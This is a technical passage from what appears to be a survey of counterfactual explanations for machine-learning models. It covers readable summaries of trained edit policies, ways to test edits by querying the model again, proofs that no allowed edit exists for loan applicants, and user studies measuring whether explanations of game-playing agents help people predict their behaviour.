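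A small loss of validity shows that the tree flips decisions nearly as often as the policy, but the two may do so with different edits. With the invented lender, a policy that always raises income and a tree that always raises savings could both flip every refusal without ever choosing the same action. *Fidelity*, the share of cases in which the tree and the policy agree, would reveal this difference, but Chen and colleagues don't report it. A reader can therefore use the tree in place of the policy, but can't tell whether it describes the policy accurately.

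How often a tree reproduces a whole edit also depends on the edit's length, as well as the tree's fidelity. If a tree agrees with the policy on 95% of actions, and the disagreements are independent, it will reproduce about 90% of two-step edits in full, but about 18% of 33-step edits, which the small step sizes in Saleem and colleagues' experiments can require. In the other cases, the tree might still flip the output by another route.

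Making the tree larger usually improves fidelity but makes the tree harder to understand. A tree with three tests per input has at most eight leaves, which someone could learn in a few minutes, but a tree with ten tests per input can have 1,024. An applicant could still follow the ten tests that apply to her, but hardly anyone could keep the whole policy in mind, and the purpose of fitting a tree was to make that possible.

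### FARE and its readable version

De Toni, Lepri and Passerini (2023), in *Synthesizing explainable counterfactual policies for algorithmic recourse with program synthesis*, made readable actions part of the design. They object that existing methods don't explain their advice, such as why someone should get a better degree instead of changing jobs. In FARE, the hybrid of policy and tree search mentioned earlier, each action is a function with an argument, such as "change income" with the argument 500. Experts write the list of functions, leave out protected attributes such as age and sex, and set conditions that a person must meet before an action is allowed. A STOP action ends the plan.

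Each action also has a cost, which depends on the person's current situation. De Toni and colleagues drew a graph by hand of how some features affect the cost of changing others, so a better salary can be easier to get after a degree than before one. In their illustration, the same actions cost 15 in one order and 28 in another.

To choose an action a in state s, the tree search looks for the highest value of

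Q(s, a) + U(s, a) + exp(−(cost + repetition penalty))

Q is the expected reward, and U encourages the search to try actions it has rarely tested. The last term favours low-cost actions and penalises repeated use of the same function. If the cost and penalty add up to 1, the term is 0.37, and if they add up to 3, it is 0.05. The reward is 0 for a failed plan and λᵀ for a successful plan of T actions, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.9, for example, a successful two-action plan gets a reward of 0.81 and a successful five-action plan gets 0.59.

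Successful plans go into a buffer, and the policy network trains on them to imitate the search, which should improve its next suggestions. De Toni and colleagues report that FARE needs orders of magnitude fewer queries to the model being explained than existing methods. They also found that keeping a small amount of search after training works better than using the network alone.

Nobody can read the network, though, so they build a second version, called E-FARE, from its plans:

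1. They sample plans from the trained system. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* describes a version built from 300 plans per dataset.
2. They draw a graph with one node for each function, plus a starting node and a STOP node.
3. They trace each plan through the graph, and store at each node the person's features at that point and the action that came next.
4. At each node, they fit a decision tree that predicts the next action from the person's features.

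To advise a new applicant, the program begins at the starting node and uses the tree there to choose an action. It then updates her features, moves to the node for that action, and uses the tree at that node to choose the next action. This continues until the program reaches STOP, or fails because the plan has reached the maximum length. The path through each tree gives the reason for the action chosen.

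De Toni and colleagues give "income > 5000 and education = bachelor" as an example of such a reason. Suppose this rule leads to their other example, changing income by 500. An applicant with a bachelor's degree and an income of 5,200 meets both conditions, so the program raises her income to 5,700 and goes to the node for income changes. The explanation she receives is that she earns more than 5,000 and has a bachelor's degree.

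The rule describes the people to whom the program gives this advice, though she could easily take it to mean that the lender has an income threshold of 5,000 or prefers graduates. FARE sorts each numerical feature into ranges before the policy receives it, so 5,000 may just be the edge of a range. The degree condition could repeat one that the experts wrote into the list of functions, or reflect a cost graph in which graduates get raises more easily. The rule also doesn't answer the question about degrees and jobs, because it doesn't show what each option costs or whether it would get her the loan.

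### What E-FARE leaves out

FARE's search can test possible plans for each applicant on the model being explained. E-FARE doesn't query that model while it runs, so it stops when it predicts that the plan is sufficient, and the lender might still refuse the applicant after she completes it. A single query to the lender's model with her final features would reveal this, so there is little reason to skip the check when the model is available.

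FARE's network also keeps a memory of the plan so far, whereas E-FARE uses only the most recent function and the person's current features. If two applicants reach the same node with the same features but by different routes, E-FARE gives them the same next step, while FARE could give them different ones.

Some people may also be unlike anyone in the sampled plans. De Toni and colleagues fit the trees once, to successful plans, without DAgger's correction step, so a wrong action may lead to a combination of features for which the trees have no examples. The trees also have no examples of people for whom FARE found no plan. The program can still give such people advice, with reasons that look as clear as anyone else's.

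The costs are a limitation of both versions. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* gives the example of a loan applicant whose expenses are high because of an illness. Advice to spend less each month may suit the average customer but not her. The paper's method asks people to choose between possible plans, and the plans it produces have costs up to 50% lower for them than those from methods that ignored personal preferences. A readable rule at least makes the problem easier to notice, because the applicant can see that her illness isn't among the conditions.

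### A faithful rule can be wrong about the model

Suppose a tree states the rule from the start of this section, "raise income if savings are below £20,000, and otherwise raise savings", and agrees with the policy for every applicant. Its fidelity is 100%. Here is what the rule does for two of the invented lender's applicants, who both earn £25,000 and need 80 points:

| Savings | Points | The policy's edit | Smallest raise that would be enough |
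|---|---|---|---|
| £19,000 | 69 | Income up £5,500 | £5,500 |
| £21,000 | 71 | Savings up £9,000 | £4,500 |

The lender's scoring does not change at £20,000 in savings. Income counts the same above and below that amount, and the second applicant could have got the loan with a raise half the size of her increase in savings. The threshold comes from the policy, which may have learned it because few people in the training data had that much in savings, or because training stopped too soon.

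A more faithful tree would only reproduce the false threshold more exactly. A rougher summary of the policy might describe the lender more accurately. For example, the rule "Raise income by £500 for each missing point" differs from the policy for everyone with more than £20,000 in savings, but it matches the lender's points system exactly.

The seven-pets rule is a different kind of shortcut because it is true of both the policy and the model. It misleads only someone who assumes it covers every way to get a loan.

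Researchers can test whether a condition comes from the policy by training another policy, with the same actions and reward, on a model whose rules are known. If the £20,000 threshold appears again when that model has no threshold, the search is probably producing it.

An auditor who only wants to understand the lender could skip the edit policy and fit a tree to the lender's decisions, as LORE does in the neighbourhood of one input. That tree could also have errors, but it wouldn't inherit any from the policy. The policy's rules matter more to someone checking the advice. If a bank advised men to seek a raise and women to save more, a regulator could find the pattern in a tree that faithfully represented the policy, even if the loan model ignored gender.

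## How can edits be tested, on the model and on people?

A decision tree fitted to an edit policy describes the policy, so even a faithful tree can still be wrong about the lender's model. Anyone who can query that model can test the edits on it directly, but only a test on people can show whether the edits have taught them anything about the model.

### Sending the edit back to the model

The simplest check is to send the edited input to the explained model again and record the output. This is useful because some methods search on something other than that model. LORE, for example, looks for edits that change the prediction of a small local decision tree. When Samoilescu and colleagues sent LORE's edits to the real classifiers, only 10% to 26% received the desired output, depending on the dataset. They blame the tree's poor approximation of the real decision boundary. They had also made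 LORE's search ten times smaller to fit a time limit, although they say this didn't affect its performance significantly.

The same check showed that images edited to explain game-playing agents often fail to change the agent's action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, introduced a network that alters an image from an Atari game with the aim of making the agent choose a different action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, fed such images back to several agents. Only 17% to 28% of the images produced the intended action, compared with 46% to 70% for their own method. They point out that the older method's training did not directly require the finished image to change the agent's action.

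Even this check wasn't exact. The agents normally receive four successive frames, which lets them detect movement, but Huber and colleagues' method generates only one. To query an agent, the researchers copied the edited frame four times, so the input showed no movement. Some edits may have failed for that reason.

A test that queries the model again should use the edit as a person will read it, after any rounding. CFRL's validity figures are already measured on that version, because the model evaluates each record after post-processing.

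### Undoing the changes

A successful re-query shows that the whole edit works, but some of its changes may be unnecessary. To check, one can restore some of the changed features to their original values and query the model again. An edit with k changes has 2ᵏ − 2 partial versions, not counting the original input and the full edit.

Samoilescu and colleagues give an example of an edit that suits this test well. The original record describes a married 40-year-old man with a master's degree who works 40 hours a week in a white-collar job. The model being explained predicts that he earns more than $50,000. The edit gives him a doctorate, moves him to a professional occupation and cuts his week to 28 hours. The prediction then falls to $50,000 or less, and a reader may wonder why a doctorate would lower his income.

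Three changes leave six partial edits to query:

| Education | Occupation | Weekly hours | Output | What a predicted income of $50,000 or less would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | Professional | 28 | $50,000 or less | The doctorate wasn't needed |
| Doctorate | White-Collar | 28 | Not published | The new occupation wasn't needed |
| Doctorate | Professional | 40 | Not published | The shorter week wasn't needed |
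| Masters | Professional | 40 | Not published | The new occupation is enough by itself |
| Masters | White-Collar | 28 | Not published | The shorter week is enough by itself |
| Doctorate | White-Collar | 40 | Not published | The doctorate is enough by itself, which would suggest a fault in the model |

We know the output in the top row because Samoilescu and colleagues print several edits of this man's record, including one that is the same except that he keeps his master's degree. The explanation therefore doesn't need the doctorate. The policy may have added it because of the limits on permitted changes, which were sampled at random for these examples and aren't printed, or because training left it with a tendency to make needless changes.

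The two most useful queries now keep the master's degree and make only one of the other changes each. If neither lowers the prediction, both the new occupation and the shorter week are needed to lower it. If only one does, the other change was also unnecessary. If both do, each change is a separate explanation, and the policy combined them into one.

The queries that include the doctorate would show how it interacts with the other changes. Suppose the shorter week lowers the prediction when he has a master's degree but not when he has a doctorate. The model would then associate a doctorate with higher income, as one might expect, and the policy's edit would include a change that works against its goal.

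Fully undoing a change doesn't show whether a smaller change would have been enough. If the man keeps his master's degree, takes the professional job and still gets a prediction above $50,000 at 40 hours, the prediction must change somewhere between 40 and 28 hours. Repeatedly halving the range would find the exact hour in four queries, if the prediction changes only once in that range.

Two other edits from the same policy raise age as well as capital gain. A 17-year-old office worker becomes 27 and receives a capital gain of $8,231, and a 19-year-old salesperson becomes 29 and receives $8,317. In the other 18 printed edits towards a higher income, the capital gain was enough without any change in age. The extra ten years may be unnecessary, which could be tested by querying the model once for each person with the new capital gain and the original age.

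The number of partial edits grows quickly with the number of changes. An edit with ten changes has 1,022 partial edits, and one with 31, the average number of values NTD-CFE changed in one of Sun and colleagues' tests, has more than two billion. A faster procedure goes through the changes once, undoes each in turn, and leaves it undone if the output stays flipped. This takes one query per change, but the result can depend on the order. For example, if the new occupation and the shorter week are each enough to flip the output, the procedure drops whichever it tests first and keeps the other as the explanation.

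Some partial edits also describe inputs that hardly exist. If an edit raises a teenager's age and gives her a doctorate, undoing only the age leaves a 17-year-old with a doctorate. The model's output for her may be an artifact of extrapolation, as in the pockets that Laugel and colleagues found. Edits made through latent codes are hard to undo in part, because a face or a heart trace that has changed everywhere has no obvious parts to restore. One could restore a patch of the image or half a second of the trace, but the model might respond to the join between the original and edited data.

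### Comparing the edit with the best possible one

An edit can pass the reversal test and still be much larger than necessary. In the last section's example, the policy's edit added £9,000 to an applicant's £21,000 in savings, when a raise of £4,500 would have been enough. The edit passes because it contains a single change, and undoing that change brings back the refusal. Someone has to search for a better edit to catch the problem.

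For some models, a program can find the closest edit and prove that nothing closer exists. Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023), in *GAM Coach*, do this for generalised additive models, which add up a separate score for each feature and sometimes for pairs of features. Leaving out the pairs, the total score of an input x is

S(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

and the model gives the favourable output when S(x) is at least 0. The kind of model they use sorts each feature's values into ranges and gives each range a fixed score. An edit is then a choice of ranges. Let v be 1 if the edit moves a feature into a particular range and 0 if it doesn't, let d be the distance of that move and let g be the score it gains. The best edit is the solution of

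min Σ d · v,  subject to Σ g · v ≥ −S(x), with at most one move per feature

Standard software for integer linear programming solves problems of this form exactly. Wang and colleagues built their tool to give loan applicants plans they can adjust, but researchers could also use the same solver to test edit policies. They would train a policy using only queries to a model of this type, then compare its edits with the solver's.

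Comparing the policy's edits with the solver's would help show which patterns come from the policy and which from the model. Nearly all of CFRL's edits towards a higher income add a capital gain. If the solver also added capital gains for the same people, the pattern would come from the model and the distance measure. If it found smaller edits to working hours, the pattern would come from the policy. The comparison is fair only when both methods use the same distance measure and permit the same changes. A good result on an additive model wouldn't guarantee one on a deep network, where a feature's effect can depend on many others.

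### Does the edit survive retraining?

An applicant may need a year to carry out an edit, and the bank may replace its model in that time. The closest edit is the most likely to fail under the new model because it only just changes the decision, so a search that rewards small edits tends to produce fragile ones. In the invented lender's case, a raise of £5,000 brings the applicant to exactly the 80 points she needs. If a new version of the model requires 81, she is refused again, whereas a raise of £5,500 would still have been enough.

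One can measure stability by retraining the explained model and counting how many of the old edits still receive the desired output. Retraining on newer data shows how well the advice would last. Retraining on the same data with different random starting values gives a second model for the transfer test described earlier, which helps to distinguish patterns in the lending data from those that arose by chance in training.

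The policy needs its own version of the test. Samoilescu and colleagues report how much validity varied across random seeds and classifiers, with a standard deviation of 13.7 percentage points on the forest data. But two policies trained for the same lender's model could both flip every output and still give the same applicant different advice. Comparing their edits person by person would reveal this. If one policy raises her income and the other raises her savings, that difference comes from the policies rather than the lender's model.

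### Proving that no allowed edit exists

When a policy finds no edit for someone, either the policy has failed or no permitted edit exists. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tell which. The method is to list every input the person could reach through permitted changes, called the *reachable set*, and query the model on each one. If any reachable input gets the desired output, an edit exists. If the list is complete and no input gets that output, no edit exists. If the list is incomplete and contains no success, the method abstains.

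Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features, whether a loan applicant has applied before and whether she is 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. The most accurate classifier for the example's 150 people makes these predictions:

| Applied before | 60 or older | People who repaid | People who didn't | Prediction | Other inputs she can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 25 | 10 | Will repay | All three |
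| No | Yes | 25 | 11 | Will repay | Yes, yes |
| Yes | No | 25 | 12 | Will repay | Yes, yes |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 27 | Won't repay | None |

The 42 people in the bottom row can't do anything to change the prediction, and 15 of them would have repaid. A counterfactual explanation still exists for them, because the prediction would have been favourable if they hadn't applied before. That explanation may help them understand or contest the decision.

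An optimiser builds the list for a real applicant by finding the smallest permitted change, adding the resulting input to the list, ruling that change out and repeating until no permitted change remains. If the model evaluates the inputs in this order, the first one to get the desired output comes from the smallest permitted change that works. This would provide an exact comparison for any model that accepts queries, including a neural network. The lists can become enormous, so Kothari and colleagues divide the features into groups that don't constrain one another and list the possibilities for each group separately.

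Testers can sometimes show that an applicant has an edit that works without querying the model on any of the inputs she could reach. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 people who repaid their loans, and she could reach the records of 50 of them. If the model wrongly refuses only 30 of the 1,000, it must accept at least 20 of those 50, so at least one edit would work for her.

Kothari and colleagues applied the method to three credit datasets, with rules that nobody could reasonably dispute, such as that a longer account history means a higher age. They then checked two existing methods against the results. The figures for DiCE, as percentages of all refused applicants, are:

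| Dataset | Explained model | No allowed edit exists | DiCE proposes an impossible edit | DiCE finds nothing although an edit exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC (home-equity credit) | XGBoost | 22.3% | 42.1% | 21.1% |
| HELOC | Random forest | 31.3% | 29.5% | 19.8% |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 7.1% | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| German Credit | Random forest | 28.6% | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | XGBoost | 16.5% | 34.7% | 5.0% |
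| Give Me Some Credit | Random forest | 0.2% | 57.7% | 2.3% |

With XGBoost on the HELOC data, DiCE gave only 15% of refused applicants an edit they could carry out, although such an edit existed for 78%. DiCE can enforce some rules about single features, but not rules that link features. A high validity score wouldn't have revealed the problem, because impossible edits can still flip the model's output.

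Simple rules can also make a model look more responsive than it is. With a logistic regression on the HELOC data, 22% of refused applicants had no allowed edit. When Kothari and colleagues kept only the rules about whole numbers and which features can't fall, a second method, AR, seemed to find an edit for about 99%.

The two HELOC models in the table were about equally accurate, but the share of refused applicants without any allowed edit differed by nine percentage points. If a bank replaced one model with the other, advice that used to work could stop working for some customers and leave them with no allowed edit. The bank wouldn't see this in its usual accuracy tests.

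Kothari and colleagues didn't test a trained edit policy. A stepwise policy whose transition rule contains all the constraints can't propose an impossible edit, so the main concern would be the edits it misses. If the policy flipped 70% of refusals when allowed edits could flip 78%, 8 points of the shortfall would come from the policy and 22 from the model. Without the reachable sets, we couldn't separate the two. The method gives proofs only when features have a finite number of values and the rules are deterministic, so it couldn't handle the probabilistic transition rules that Verma and colleagues allow.

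### Can people predict the model?

*Simulatability* is how well a person who has seen a model's explanations can predict its output on new inputs. A false account of the model should lead to wrong predictions, so nobody has to judge whether the person's account sounds right.

It does so only if the new inputs are well chosen. Here is how the applicant who took £35,000 for the lender's minimum income would do on four new cases:

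| New applicant | Points (80 needed) | Lender's decision | Her prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income £40,000, savings £20,000 | 100 | Accept | Accept |
| Income £20,000, savings £10,000 | 50 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Income £35,000, savings £5,000 | 75 | Refuse | Accept |
| Income £30,000, savings £20,000 | 80 | Accept | Refuse |

She would get full marks on a test made up of cases like the top two, even though her belief is false. Researchers also need to know how well people score without explanations. If the lender refuses 70% of the applicants in the test, someone who always answers "refuse" scores 70%.

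Three user studies come close to this kind of test, but all of them test explanations of reinforcement-learning agents that play games. The edits come from generative networks, a tree search or a database of past games. None come from a trained edit policy, so the studies are useful here mainly for their designs and for what can be learned from them about measuring understanding.

Only one of the studies covered here, *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023), asked people to predict what the agent would do. It used a game on a five-by-five grid, in which the agent has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls can block the shot, and the agent can chop them down or walk around them. Participants studied ten situations for each of two agents. For each situation, they saw the agent's action and two altered situations in which it would have acted differently. They then predicted the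 agent's action in ten new situations, without being shown any explanations.

Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks. People who had studied edits from RACCER, which uses a tree search, predicted 76.2% of actions correctly, compared with 70.9% for those who had studied edits from GANterfactual-RL. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to only about half a question out of ten. Every group saw edits, so the study doesn't show how much people could have predicted just from watching ten actions and knowing the rules.

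In a separate test on the same game, all of RACCER's edits produced the intended action, but only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's did. If the edits in the user study were similar, many people shown GANterfactual-RL's edits were learning from false examples. The study's result might then be due more to how often the edits worked than to which kind of edit is easier to interpret.

### Describing a strategy and finding a fault

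Huber and colleagues asked people to describe agents' strategies rather than predict their actions. They trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards, so that each agent's strategy centered on a different object, such as ghosts or power pills. Participants saw five situations per agent and picked the objects they thought mattered most to its strategy, with one point available per agent. One group saw only the situations and the agent's actions, while two others also saw edited versions of the situations.

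| Group | Participants kept | Average score out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 30 | 0.80 |
| Edits from Olson and colleagues' method | 28 | 1.18 |
| Edits from GANterfactual-RL | 23 | 1.65 |

The gain from GANterfactual-RL over no edits is large and statistically significant, but part of it may come from how participants were excluded. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who never looked at the edits for at least one agent. Nobody in the group without edits could be excluded this way, so the other groups may have been left with more careful participants.

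Understanding the strategies didn't help people choose between the agents. When Huber and colleagues asked which agent would score more points or survive longer, the groups did about equally well. They suggest that choosing correctly also requires knowledge of the game, because many people assume the agent that survives longer will score more, when an aggressive agent can score more by eating blue ghosts. Gajcin and Dusparic similarly asked people which of two agents would finish faster or at a lower cost. People chose correctly 53% of the time after seeing RACCER's edits and 59% after seeing GANterfactual-RL's, and the difference wasn't significant.

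Olson and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people identify a faulty agent. They trained two agents to play Space Invaders about equally well, but hid one agent's own ship from it. Sixty people who weren't experts in machine learning watched a video of each agent and said which one was faulty. They then studied ten counterfactuals for each agent and answered again. Half saw images from the generative network. For the other half, each counterfactual was the most similar real situation, from 25 million recorded frames, in which the agent had acted differently.

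| Type of edit | Correct before, out of 30 | Correct after, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Generated image | 17 | 27 |
| Most similar real situation | 19 | 14 |

The generated images clearly helped, and 60% of the people who saw them also identified the hidden ship, which nobody in that group had done from the videos. The real situations didn't help, and the fall from 19 to 14 could be chance. At one point the paper claims a significant improvement for both groups, but its counts contradict this for the real situations. Those situations were often very different from the one on the screen, with many aliens added or removed, so people couldn't tell which difference mattered. A more plausible image isn't necessarily more useful. People in a separate study rated real frames as more realistic than generated ones, with averages of 4.97 and 4.00 out of 6, but the generated images were more helpful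 for learning.

The edits passed the test on people, but what people learned may not have depended on the edits being valid. When Huber and colleagues re-queried this method on the same two agents, only 17% to 18% of its images led to the intended action. In the images for the faulty agent, the ship never moved, and noticing this was enough to find the fault. Someone using the edits to learn which situation makes the agent turn left would usually have been misled.

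### Why satisfaction is a poor measure

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing what they learned, but their answers can contradict the test results. All 60 participants in the Space Invaders study said the explanations were useful, including the group that became no better at finding the fault.

In the Pac-Man study, the people who learned most were no more satisfied than those who saw no edits. People who saw edits from the older method scored higher than the group without edits but were less satisfied, with an average rating of 3.20 out of 5 compared with 3.77. Huber and colleagues suggest that interpreting the edits took extra effort. Some participants also complained about visual flaws in the images.

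Ratings like these measure how an explanation feels to read, and a false belief can feel as clear as a true one. The applicant who wrongly believes the minimum income is £35,000 might well rate her explanation highly.

Ratings are still useful for deciding how to present an explanation. In a study with 41 online workers, Wang and colleagues found that people considered *GAM Coach* usable and preferred plans adapted to their own circumstances over generic ones. The study's records of how people used the tool may be better evidence of understanding. Participants who tried different inputs were often puzzled by counterintuitive patterns in the loan model, which means they had noticed the patterns and compared them with what they expected.

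The human evaluations of trained edit policies described earlier also collected judgements. Neither Ziegenbein and colleagues' raters nor the chemists who commented on RLHEX's molecules had to predict what the explained model would do with a new input.

A prediction test for CFRL would be fairly simple to run. One group would see 20 census records with the income model's outputs, and three other groups would see the same records and outputs with edits from CFRL, a random search or an exact solver. Everyone would predict the model's output for new records, including some for people with a small capital gain or much shorter working hours. If the CFRL group did better than the group without edits, people would have learned something about the model from the edits. If it did no better than the random-search group, the trained policy would have saved computing time without making the model easier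 to understand than random search does.
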